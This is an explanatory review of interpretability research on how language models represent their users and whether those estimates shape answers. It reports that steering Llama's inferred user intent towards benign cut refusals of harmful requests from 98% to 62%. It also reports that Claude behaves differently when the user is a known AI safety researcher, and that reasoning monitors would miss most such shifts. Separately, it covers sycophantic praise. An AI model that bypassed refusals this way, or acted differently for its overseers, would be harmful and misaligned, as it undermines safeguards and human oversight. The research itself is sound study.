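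Two other differences make the drop hard to interpret. The explicit-cue probes learned what the user had claimed, but the researchers scored them on natural conversations against the model's own answers, which may be wrong about the user. The "natural" texts also include the adversarial prompts, which make up more than half of the corpus and are not typical conversation.

The study has no comparison with a classifier that uses only word counts, so some of the 0.70 on natural conversations could also come from wording. Garg argues that a real test of a user estimate would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. Natural conversations come closer to this than ones with statements like "I don't have much money", but their wording still contains many clues.

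Models' behaviour also differs between the two kinds of cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compared six cues on seven models, in 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. When users stated the attribute in their message, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. They did so in 9 combinations with real conversation histories and in 1 with names in the system prompt. The differences found with conversation histories exactly matched those from another cue in only two of the nine combinations. On two tasks, the contrast between Black and White users reversed between explicit statements and conversation histories.

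The researchers conclude that models don't seem to link a user's history to the internal representation of an explicit label. A person who writes "I am a woman" before a question may also be asking the model to take this into account, a request that a chat history doesn't contain. Either way, an edit based on explicit statements may change behaviour that rarely occurs in ordinary use. Belief self-distillation reduces this risk by training on the model's estimates from whole conversations.

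### A common default user

The vectors *v* for different users are very similar. Their average cosine with the overall mean is about 0.9 in all three models, and since 0.9² is 0.81, only about a fifth of a typical vector (by squared length) is specific to the user. The researchers applied their probes to the mean and found a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only "benign" had high confidence, at 0.98. The researchers note that this default probably depends on the conversations they chose.

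The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how the models represent differences between users. CKA measures whether conversations that get similar vectors in one model also get similar vectors in another, with 1 as a perfect match. The three pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, against 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations. Some agreement is expected because the models processed the same texts and the researchers trained all the maps on the same thirteen questions. Shuffling removes this expected agreement along with any deeper similarity, so the shuffled score is an easy baseline to beat.

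The team also tested whether one model's probe could read another model's estimates. They found the rotation that best aligned the two models' average vectors for each option, then used it to move the first model's vector into the second model's space in cases where the models disagreed about a user. The second model's probe then read the first model's estimate 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

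According to their appendix, Holmov and colleagues only read the rotated vector with a probe and didn't write it into the second model. The result therefore shows that the models encode users in partly compatible ways. They describe this as the second model adopting the first one's belief, but they didn't test whether an estimate from one model can change another's behaviour.

Studies of other concepts suggest that such an edit could work. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that steering vectors kept much of their effect after the same kind of rotation, though vectors computed in the target model usually worked better. The *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a more flexible map to carry steering directions from small models to large ones, but notes that another study had mixed or negative results with such maps.

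### Motive and refusal

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found in *Who's asking?* (2024) that whether a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request depends on who it takes the user to be. Belief self-distillation makes it possible to test whether refusal also depends on the motive the model attributes to the user. Refusal is a more demanding test of the edit than the thirteen questions, because the researchers never trained B to change refusals.

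They first measured how far Llama's *v* extended along the direction from adversarial to benign intent for 390 prompts from a set of forbidden questions. This measurement predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse. On its own, that is weak evidence about the user estimate, because the prompts differ in how harmful they are, and a number that reflected only the harmfulness of the request could predict refusals just as well.

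In the next experiment, the request stayed the same and only the edit varied. The researchers gave Llama a standard set of harmful requests and measured how often it refused:

| Edit | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Intent, towards benign | 62% |
| Gender, from female to male | 87% |
| Random directions, average of three | 87% |

Editing intent lowered refusals by 36 percentage points. Editing gender lowered them by 11, the same as a random edit of equal size, so about 11 points of the drop from editing intent probably come from disturbing the activations in any direction, and the remaining 25 from the specific direction of the edit. As the researchers increased the edit's strength, the refusal rate levelled off well above zero. They conclude that the inferred motive influences the decision to refuse but doesn't determine it alone.

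This effect on refusals is better evidence that the model uses the estimate than flipped multiple-choice answers are. If *v* only affected how the model answers questions about the user, editing it should not change refusals any more than a random edit does. But the experiment covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and compares *v* with only three random directions.

Zhong and colleagues found a different pattern in a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. They stated the user's identity in the prompt and used borderline requests rather than plainly harmful ones. On average, well-known people in AI received outright refusals about as often as ordinary users did, but the answers they received differed in tone and content, and the effect varied from person to person. Compared with ordinary users, one well-known figure faced suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often. Another faced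 it 14 points more often and received 13 points less substantive help. When the team repeated the study on GLM-5.2, the differences in suspicion between individuals were not significant.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Telling a model that a user is benign might have little effect when there is good reason to doubt it, whereas editing the model's activations bypasses any such doubt. Famous names also carry many associations besides good or bad intent. In both cases, the influence may not be visible in what the model writes. Zhong and colleagues found explicit mentions of recognising the user in Claude's reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials.

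### Four traits on almost one axis

It is less clear that the edit changed the model's estimate of the user's *motive*. When Holmov and colleagues compared their steering directions, four of them pointed almost the same way:

- from adversarial to benign intent
- from sceptical to trusting of AI
- from low to high tolerance for AI errors
- from a hostile to a conversational style

The average cosine between these directions was 0.91. Two random directions in a space of 128 numbers would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. With a cosine of 0.91, an edit of size 10 towards benign intent also moves the activation by 9.1 along the direction for trust in AI. About a sixth of the edit's squared length is at right angles to that direction.

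The researchers therefore treat intent as a stand-in for the whole group. Their refusal result could equally come from a model that now takes the user to be more trusting, more forgiving of mistakes or more polite. The gender control doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because gender is not in the group. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that directions for different features are rarely at exact right angles, but these four are nearly parallel.

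A high cosine still doesn't show how much an edit leaks into other traits. Raj steered four models along directions for seven behaviours and found that the similarity between two directions only modestly predicted how much steering one behaviour affected the other. To show what the edit did, the researchers would have to report how often editing intent flipped the answers on the other three traits, and whether editing those traits lowers refusals as much as editing intent does.

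Holmov and colleagues interpret the four directions as a single general impression of whether a user is friendly or hostile, which may be why they are so close. The choice of data could also explain the closeness. If Llama tends to label the writers of adversarial prompts as ill-intentioned, sceptical, intolerant of errors and hostile, and ordinary users as the opposite, then all four differences between averages largely reflect the difference between WildJailbreak and WildChat.

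In that case, the shared axis might represent the kind of request more than the kind of person. Editing it could make the later layers process a harmful request more like an ordinary one, even though its words have not changed. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models have separate directions for an instruction's harmfulness and for refusing, and the shared axis could overlap with either. To separate the person from the request, one could compute the intent direction only from pairs of conversations that end in the same request, where only the earlier messages suggest a good or bad motive.

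## Recognition or critique: editing what the sender of a message wants

Kwon's July 2026 study uses pairs of messages that end in the same words and differ only in what comes before, a comparison the refusal experiment lacked. In one everyday case, someone shares a project they have just finished, hoping for some recognition, and the model criticises the code. In another, someone sends a raw line late at night, and the model checks on their wellbeing. Kwon argues that in both cases the model responds to the surface of the message and misses what the sender was doing by sending it.

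A message's *communicative intention* is what the sender was doing with it. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who linked what speakers mean to what they intend, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains. Kwon asks separately whether a model represents this intention and whether the model's reply acts on it.

### Sixty objects, introduced in two ways

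For each of 60 objects, Kwon wrote two messages that differ only in their opening. In the recognition version, the sender shares the object without asking for an assessment, and in the critique version the sender asks for one ("be blunt"). Both then end with the same text, for example "Okay, here it is", the name of the object, and "It works now". Each kind of opening has eight phrasings.

A linear probe reads the activations at the last token. The closing words are the same in both versions, so any difference in those activations must have come from the opening through attention. Kwon always tested the probe on phrasings that were not in its training data.

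The probe scored 1.00 on all six models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. A classifier that used only word counts scored between 0.46 and 0.48, no better than chance. On Garg's measure, the probe made all the improvement possible over word counts, while the Harvard probes made far less. Kwon could also read the intention in base checkpoints, the versions of the models before they were trained as assistants, so models seem to learn this distinction from predicting text.

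The careful design matters because a probe can easily get a perfect score without it. When Kwon used openings with clearly different vocabulary and did not hold any phrasings back, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, even very early ones. To check whether the probe was only detecting that the sender had asked for something, Kwon also tested messages in which both senders make a request. The one who wants recognition says "please just celebrate this with me". On four models, the probe's best scores were between 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

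Even so, the 1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks that the model inferred something about the sender. Word counts fail on new phrasings partly because they treat synonyms as unrelated words, and any system that understands English can tell "be blunt" from an opening that asks for nothing. The result shows that the activations carry the opening's meaning as well as its vocabulary, but not that the model has worked out anything the sender left unsaid.

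It also doesn't show how the probe would do on ordinary messages. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B that were near perfect on data like their training data. On role-playing scenarios of a different kind, the best probe scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Kwon's test of the probe on 23 messages written without a template, such as one from somebody who had just run a first 5k, classified all of them correctly. But Kwon wrote those messages too, and offers them only as a rough check.

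### Wishes that the sender never states

Inference better describes what the model does when the sender only implies a wish. Kwon also tested implied versions of recognition and critique. On a seventh model, Qwen2.5-32B, the probe scored 0.93 on implied intentions and 0.99 on stated ones.

Another set of messages comes from people describing a difficulty. Some want the support of being heard, and others want help solving the problem. The core of the message is neutral, and only the surrounding context suggests which they want. The probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on the six models, compared with 0.57 for word counts. With 40 messages for each intention, the probe's advantage is real but modest.

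Probes for a third contrast, between venting and asking for solutions, scored 1.00 and 0.97 on the two models tested. But word counts alone scored 0.79, because it's hard to write "I just need to be heard" without words that reveal the purpose. Kwon points out that it may never be possible to test some intentions with neutral wording.

### Unrequested feedback

To find out whether the models act on the intention, Kwon scored their replies to the 60 recognition messages. A reply counts as honouring the sender's wish if it only acknowledges the achievement, and as a failure if it offers feedback, criticism or help. The table gives the share of replies that honoured the wish, before and after steering towards recognition:

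| Model | Default | Steered | Layer edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% | 30 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% | 16 of 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% | 19 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% | 41 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% | 22 of 32 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% | 22 of 32 |

Three of the six models gave unrequested feedback to at least a third of the people who wanted recognition. The other three rarely did, and Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest, performed best. The probe identified the intention perfectly in all six, so its accuracy doesn't predict which models will act on the intention they represent.

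Large gaps between what a probe can read from a model and what the model acts on also occur in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, while the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards.

The size of Kwon's gap depends on the scoring, which searches each reply for phrases that offer feedback. As a check, Kwon and two volunteers also labeled replies by hand. A second automatic measure compared the overall meaning of each reply with examples of feedback and acknowledgment. It agreed with the phrase list on 90% to 98% of steered replies but on only 57% to 88% of default ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, it put the default rate at 90% instead of 60%, which would leave almost no failure to correct. According to Kwon, the second measure responds to tone, so it credits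 warm replies even when they go on to offer tips. It is partly a matter of taste whether "That's fantastic!" followed by a few tips disappoints the sender.

### Steering towards recognition

Kwon used the probe's weights as the steering vector and added it at the last token position while the model wrote its reply. The strength is a multiple of the average activation length at that layer, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as an average activation, which is a very large edit. On Qwen2.5-3B, a strength of 0.5 raised the share of wishes the model honoured from 65% to 82%, a strength of 1 raised it to 98%, and a strength of 1.5 made the text incoherent.

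Kwon had to search for a layer where steering worked, and for four of the models did so using the same messages used to report the result. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon also chose the layer and strength on half the objects and tested on the other half. Steering still improved the result on that other half, from 70% to 100% for Qwen and from 53% to 87% for Llama.

Telling the model what the sender wants works about as well as the edit. On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction raised the rate to 93%, and combining it with the edit raised the rate to 100%. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate from 65% to 45%, apparently because the model treated it as encouragement to help.

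The random controls make the effect look less secure. Kwon steered 24 messages towards critique and then towards recognition, and counted how many more replies offered feedback when steered towards critique. The difference was 14 on Qwen2.5-3B (17 replies against 3) and 16 on Qwen2.5-7B (19 against 3). Among 48 random vectors of the same size, the largest differences, positive or negative, were 13 and 15, so the real vector beat the best random one by only one reply on each model.

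The effect also depends on the length of the reply. In a repeat with replies of up to 100 tokens instead of 45, the difference on Qwen2.5-3B fell to 4, well inside the range of random edits. The model congratulated the sender first and then went back to giving feedback. On Llama, the real vector only tied with the random ones on short replies, but on longer replies it produced a difference of 7, while the random vectors produced at most 3. Qwen2.5-7B is the most convincing case, with a difference of 14 on the longer replies.

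The edit failed this test for the contrast between support and help. The learned vector produced differences of 6 on Qwen2.5-3B and 11 on Phi-3.5-mini, while random vectors reached 19 and 16. Kwon reports this as a null result and claims only that the models represent the intention. The failure matters because this contrast requires the model to infer what the person wants, whereas the successful edits are on messages whose opening largely reveals it.

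Unlike Holmov and colleagues, Kwon also tried steering one model with a direction taken from another. Kwon used a linear map to transfer the recognition vector from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama, where it raised the rate from 56% to 100%. A random vector raised it to 69%, and the map reproduced Llama's activations poorly in general, so Kwon treats the result as only suggestive.

### Whether the model discards the intention

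Kwon calls the failure a "discard", meaning that the model represents the intention but loses it before replying. The main evidence is that the probe can read the intention at an earlier layer than the one where steering changes the reply. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe already scores 1.00 at layer 24, but steering there leaves the rate at 67%, about the same as without steering. Steering at layer 28 raises it to 100%. Openings such as "Congratulations" also become likely at layer 28, which suggests that the model settles on the kind of reply around that point. The gap between layers is much less clear on Llama. The probe scores 0.99 at layer 10, and steering there already raises the rate from 57% to 77%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

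Kwon acknowledges that a probe often succeeds at earlier layers than steering does, even for features that the model acts on. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that this happens because a concept can be present at a layer without lining up with the directions that determine the output, in which case steering there has no effect. Steering can also work best at earlier layers than probing. Bajwa and Poesio edited five neighbouring layers at once and found that layers 6 to 10 worked best for two of their three behaviours, although their probes did best at layers 19 and 20. They edited every token of the text, while Kwon edited only the last position. This may explain some of the difference, because an early edit to the whole text can still reach the reply through attention.

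A correct probe and a wrong reply don't establish that anything was lost, either. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, prove this with a small counterexample, which is easy to restate for Kwon's case. Suppose a model scores two possible replies and gives the one with the higher score:

| | Score for feedback | Score for congratulations |
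|---|---|---|
| Sender wants recognition | 0 | −1 |
| Sender wants critique | 0 | −2 |

This model always gives feedback, even when the sender wants congratulations. A probe would still read the sender's intention correctly every time. The intention also affects the model's score for congratulations, but that score never exceeds the score for feedback.

The same table shows how an edit could repair the behaviour without changing the estimate. If a researcher adds 1.5 to the score for congratulations for every sender, the two scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the model answers both people correctly. If the researcher adds 3, the scores become 2 and 1, and the model congratulates everyone, including the person who asked for criticism.

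Kwon's edit had a similar side effect. Steering the critique messages towards recognition reduced the share of replies with the requested feedback from 77% to 7% on one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. A general push away from feedback could explain these drops, but so could a changed estimate of what the sender wants, since criticism is less appropriate for someone who wants recognition.

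### "Wants recognition" or "write warmly"

The vector could represent that the sender wants recognition, or it could act as an instruction about the reply, such as "write warmly" or "offer no feedback". Kwon reports several results that bear on this question.

The edit mainly removed tips. Many default replies were already warm and then went on to offer tips, which is why the two scoring methods disagreed. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the "write warmly" explanation. Kwon also tested whether the vector only makes openings like "Congratulations" more likely. The vector is almost at right angles to the direction for such openings, with a cosine of at most 0.14. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit had the same effect on feedback when Kwon ignored the first sentence of each reply, and steering with the direction for openings mostly produced incoherent text.

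It is harder to rule out that the intention vector simply means "offer no feedback." Kwon computed a direction from the replies alone, separating those with feedback from those without, and found that its cosine with the intention vector was only 0.09 to 0.13. Kwon concludes that the vector represents an intention and doesn't just control feedback. But random vectors had cosines of up to 0.09, and the feedback direction came from a small, unbalanced set of replies. The edit was also very large. At a strength of 1, an edit with a cosine of 0.13 still moves the activation along the feedback direction by 13% of the activation's average length, and Kwon doesn't report how far it must move in that direction to suppress feedback.

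None of these results shows whether the edits changed the model's estimate of what the sender wants or only affected the reply directly. Kwon measured whether the reply offered feedback or solutions after each edit, and both explanations predict the same result on that measure. A better test would measure an outcome for which the predictions differ. For example, the edited model could sort incoming messages into "good news" and "requests for review", in a reply that leaves no room for warmth or advice. The model should move a message into "good news" if the edit made it estimate that the sender wants recognition, but not necessarily if the edit only made it reluctant to criticise.

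Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows why such tests are needed. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built a vector on Llama-3-8B that reduced agreement with users, and tested it on both sides of each topic. On matters of taste, where the model had agreed with whatever the user said, agreement fell by 89%. But the model also became 14% less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The activations for the two kinds of agreement were clearly distinguishable, yet the vector pointed equally towards both. If the test had included only false or debatable claims, the vector would have seemed to reduce only sycophancy.

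*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) concludes that a vector's name describes how it was built. The name is accurate only if the vector changes the named attribute more than it changes related ones. Warmth is hard to separate from related attributes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap, and that steering against sycophancy alone makes replies much less warm. Kwon reports that the probe can still read an implied wish for recognition after separating it from warmth, but editing that wish needs its own test.

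### Steering the assumption against steering the behaviour

Kwon believed nobody had yet treated a sender's goal as a direction that can be read and edited, but Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had done something close in April, in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to score how far each user was seeking things like validation, emotional support or information. They then trained probes on two Llama models to predict these scores, and steered the models with the probes' weights. Strengthening the assumption that a user wants emotional support, for instance, generally made the answers more validating.

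They also steered directly with probes trained on sycophantic answers, a step with no full equivalent in Kwon's study. Both edits reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but the direct edit lowered a standard automatic measure of answer quality by half or more in some cases, while the edit to the assumption lowered it by about a tenth at most. This is some evidence that the two kinds of vector do different things. The researchers think it suggests that the assumption comes between the user's message and the sycophantic answer, but concede that their vectors may capture features of language that go along with the assumption.

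Two details support that caution. Many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, so the probes on Llama's activations partly learned to predict another model's ratings of the user. Steering towards "this user wants objectivity" also made answers hedge more, although the researchers had expected it to reduce every kind of sycophancy, so the vector's label was again a poor guide to its effect.

The link between what a model assumes a user wants and how it answers also varies. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between assuming that a user wants emotional support and giving a validating answer. *Social Priors* (2026) put the same questions to a newer model and four variants of it, each shaped by different descriptions of AI users. The correlation between assumed validation-seeking and validating answers was 0.31 in the original model and 0.15 to 0.35 in three of the variants. It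 disappeared in the fourth, which was shaped by descriptions of antisocial users.

### Whether people want less criticism

Kwon states that honouring a wish for recognition is not always right, and that the same edit could suppress useful criticism. Many current models err in the other direction, by praising too much. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) compared the praise in models' replies with what the user's contribution deserved. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On moral reasoning, the figures were 53.9% and 41.9%. A reply can both overpraise a modest project and list improvements that nobody asked for.

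People may also want different things from a machine than from another person. Cheng and colleagues showed participants statements written to hint at a wish for reassurance. Comfort or encouragement was named as the expected support in 94% of answers when the statement was addressed to another person, compared with 58% when it was addressed to an AI system. A model could therefore correctly infer what a writer would want from a friend but misjudge what they want from a chatbot.

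Kwon's six models are small and old, and newer ones do respond differently to venting and to requests for advice, even in messages that weren't written for a test. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts from communities for either venting or advice, leaving out posts that used words like "vent" or "advice". Its replies to venting were more soothing, by 0.58 standard deviations, and agreed more with the writer's view of events, by 0.31. The second difference shrank to 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for topic, length, conflict and negative emotion, so the model is responding to more than those four factors. But the remaining difference could come from how the posts are written, without the model estimating what the writer wants.

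## Where an estimate of the user reaches the answer and where it does not

Kwon's models sometimes represented the user as wanting recognition but gave feedback anyway. Models can be just as inconsistent in using their estimates of who the user is. A chatbot may estimate one user's income at ten times another's and still recommend nearly the same salary to both. Yet it may suggest different novels to two people when one of them uses an emoji.

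### Expertise and reading level

Fuentes and Mueller looked for this kind of gap in a model's estimate of its user's competence. They built their expertise vector from sentences that name no profession, so that it would capture general competence rather than knowledge of a particular trade, such as carpentry. GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 common American occupations, from questions an apprentice would ask to those a veteran would ask. Three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, answered them.

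As a measure of behaviour, they averaged two standard formulas for how hard a text is to read:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

difficulty = 0.1579 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

An answer with 15 words per sentence, 1.6 syllables per word and 30% unfamiliar words gets readability scores of 9.1 and 5.5, which average 7.3. With 1.8 syllables per word and 40% unfamiliar words, the average rises to 9.3. For comparison, a set of texts rewritten for learners of English averaged 8.8 in the elementary version and 10.7 in the advanced one.

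Steering moved this average up or down as intended, by amounts that varied with the occupation. The edits were very large. Most had a strength of 5, which moves the activation five times the distance between the average expert sentence and the average novice one. Fuentes and Mueller also don't describe a random control. The result is evidence that the direction can change the answers, but the differences between users are much smaller than the edits and might have no effect on them.

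To measure those differences, the researchers added a line about the user to each question, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and collected 10,000 answers per group. The expertise score was higher, as it should be, for users with a job relevant to the question and for adults compared with children. But it also varied with attributes unrelated to whether someone can do a job. These differences didn't always follow familiar prejudices. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, while Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones.

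The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but users who called themselves high-income got harder text in most occupations.

### Why income and not race

Fuentes and Mueller compared the models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The income gap in reading level appeared only after that training. The gaps for age and education also grew, which is reasonable because a child should get a simpler answer than an adult. The models may have learned to adapt their language to what users say about themselves, and applied this to income too. Developers have also worked for years to stop models from treating people differently by race and gender, and have probably worked less on income. The study doesn't test this explanation.

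The income gap probably does not come from the model's estimate of expertise. On Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores, so an answer that followed the score would have been harder for them to read, not easier. A model might instead write more plainly, or suggest cheaper options, for someone who mentions a low income.

The claim that racial and gender differences stay inside the model is also less secure than it appears. The abstract reports that race and gender influence the expertise score, but the caption to the main results reports no significant differences for either. The instruction-tuned models gave Asian users slightly but consistently harder text, so behaviour did differ somewhat by race. Reading level is also a narrow measure, because an answer could be patronising or leave out something useful without any change in word length.

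### Hiring decisions

In a second test, the models read 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender, and answered "yes" or "no" to hiring each candidate. Steering with the expertise vector had a large effect:

| Share of candidates hired | Steered towards novice | Unedited | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
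| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

But without any edit, the candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores (0.17) than those it hired (0.16). Fuentes and Mueller found that Llama relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. So an edit along a direction can change a model's decisions even when its ordinary decisions don't follow that direction.

Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. On Llama, they ranged from 94.6% to 95.5%, a difference of one CV. The researchers count this as a case where behaviour hides what the model represents. But there was little difference to hide, because the expertise scores barely varied between groups either. They ranged from 67.0 to 67.3 on Gemma-2-9B, and the appendix reports no significant differences in these scores.

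### Ten times the income, 2% more salary

The independent researcher who ran the emoji experiments in *What gives you away* on small open models later compared such models with three commercial ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, steering the estimate of the user towards a higher social class raised the salaries the models recommended by 141%. An increase of that size would turn a recommendation of $60,000 into one of about $145,000.

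The researcher couldn't steer GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, so the researcher gave them two invented users. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about what salary to request, and the researcher waited until afterwards to ask the model what each user earned.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Aspen and boarding school | Double shifts | Ratio |
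|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated income | $800,000 to $1 million | about $85,000 | about 10.6 (at $900,000) |
| Recommended salary | about $147,500 | $145,000 | about 1.017 |

If the recommended salary had risen in proportion to the estimated income, the model would have recommended about $1.5 million to the richer user. The actual difference was $2,500, or 1.7%. Going from $85,000 to $900,000 takes about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling of the estimated income added only about half a percent to the recommended salary.

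Even the 1.7% may not be due to class, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found an average difference of almost $1,500 between users who shared a topic and demographic group. Claude showed the same general pattern as Gemini. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but mentioned Aspen and boarding school as clues.

This informal test used one pair of invented users, and the researcher does not report a margin of error or how many times the models were asked the salary question. Asking about income last prevented that question from influencing the salary advice, but the models may have worked out the user's income only when asked. Gemini could have estimated $800,000 or more from the clues still in the conversation, without having represented that estimate while it gave the salary advice.

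It is also unclear whether a good adviser would have used the estimate. The right salary for a job depends mainly on the job, so a model that knew the first user was rich should still have given both users about the same figure.

For these reasons, we can't conclude from the contrast between 141% and 2% that the larger models make less use of the same estimate. The 141% comes from an edit, and its size depends on the strength the researcher chose. Like the Harvard team's vector for social class, the direction may also partly represent talk about money, in which case the edit could raise any sum the model mentions. In the earlier experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, adding a phrase like "five-star" changed the class reading in 6 of 10 pairs of messages, although budget phrases changed it in only 1 of 16. A fairer comparison would give the small models the same two conversations without any edit.

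### Novels, holidays and chest pain

The researcher also asked the commercial models to invent characters from names alone. They gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both. Similarly, in 40 answers about chest symptoms, the models told users with six different names to seek medical attention and never dismissed the symptoms as probably nothing.

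A stereotype in a story isn't an estimate of a user, though. A model asked to invent a character named José has to give him an income, and it may choose the most typical one in its training data. A user named José who asks for a budget has revealed almost nothing about his income. The equal treatment could mean that the model has an estimate but doesn't use it, or that it has no estimate.

The models adapted their answers to questions of taste. A user who wrote with an emoji and exclamation marks was more likely to get romances and romantic comedies, while one who asked bluntly was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. When the researcher then asked the model about the first user, it consistently guessed that the user was a woman. In answers about travel, the models told users who seemed feminine more about safety and wellness, and users who seemed masculine more about surfing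 and nightlife, sometimes for similar destinations.

These examples have the opposite problem to the salary test. The answer changed, but perhaps not because of the model's estimate of the user's gender. As the researcher points out, an emoji also makes a message more whimsical, and a light-hearted request for a book might get a light-hearted suggestion whatever the user's gender.

The researcher suggests from these results that later training has left social associations in place but changed when they may influence an answer. The distinction would be roughly between harm and preference, since giving women different salary advice looks like discrimination but recommending them a different novel looks like personalisation.

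### Users the model recognises

A model has the clearest information about its user when the prompt contains a name that appeared in its training data. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce tested this mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They gave the model an email address and a memory file with the user's name and background. They used 280 identities, 70 from each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented employees of those people's organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

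The model did four tasks for which the user's identity should make no difference:

- choosing an action in an ethical dilemma and rating its confidence that it would really act that way
- estimating its chance of solving a very hard exam question
- grading an answer from 1 to 10
- responding to a request that might or might not be harmful

Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own actions with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. These differences are statistically very clear but too small to notice in a single conversation.

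Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points. Across ordinary users, Claude's average confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, which combines 0.45 of sampling noise with 0.44 of variation between identities, so the drop for Askell is nearly eight standard deviations. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but had eight of the ten largest overall shifts, and Askell and Ryan Greenblatt had the two largest. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results concern a model's response to a name and imply nothing about the people themselves.

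The loss of confidence hardly occurred with celebrities outside AI, so general fame doesn't explain it. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction as their famous colleagues did. This suggests that the effect comes partly from the employer and partly from the name.

To see whether other models do the same, the researchers ran two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing only Askell with four invented users. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, significantly so in 16. Grades were lower in 21 or 22, depending on how the answer was presented, and significantly so in about half.

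Repeating three of the tasks on GLM-5.2 with all 280 identities gave similar average shifts, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell came 45th. "Angel Diaz", an invented employee of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came second. The model can't have known Diaz by reputation, so a large shift for one identity can come from the employer, or from chance in a list of 280, rather than from recognition of the person.

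### Little sign of it in the reasoning

Claude's written reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of the 14,066 trials that the researchers inspected. They could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. But when they turned reasoning off, the well-known identities still had 80% to 83% of their effect on Claude's confidence in its own actions.

When the memory file gave an unknown user a job testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning on and 1.7 with it off. For some of these users, Claude mentioned who they were in up to a quarter of its responses. Describing someone's work apparently has much of its effect through the reasoning, unlike a recognised name, which mostly affects the answer without it.

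Zhong and colleagues found mentions of the user in 64% of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6 and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5, both older models, compared with under 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models in the study. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%. The changes in behaviour did not shrink correspondingly, so someone who monitors only the reasoning would now miss most of them.

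### What a changed prompt leaves unknown

The tests on commercial models changed the prompt, not the activations, so they can show whether a name or a mention of Aspen changes an answer, but not what happens inside the model. Gemini might have represented the user's wealth without using it for the salary advice, or it might not have represented it until the researcher asked. Askell's name might lead Claude to estimate that the user is an expert on its behaviour, or it might bring in associations from articles about Claude's uncertainty without any estimate of what this user knows or wants.

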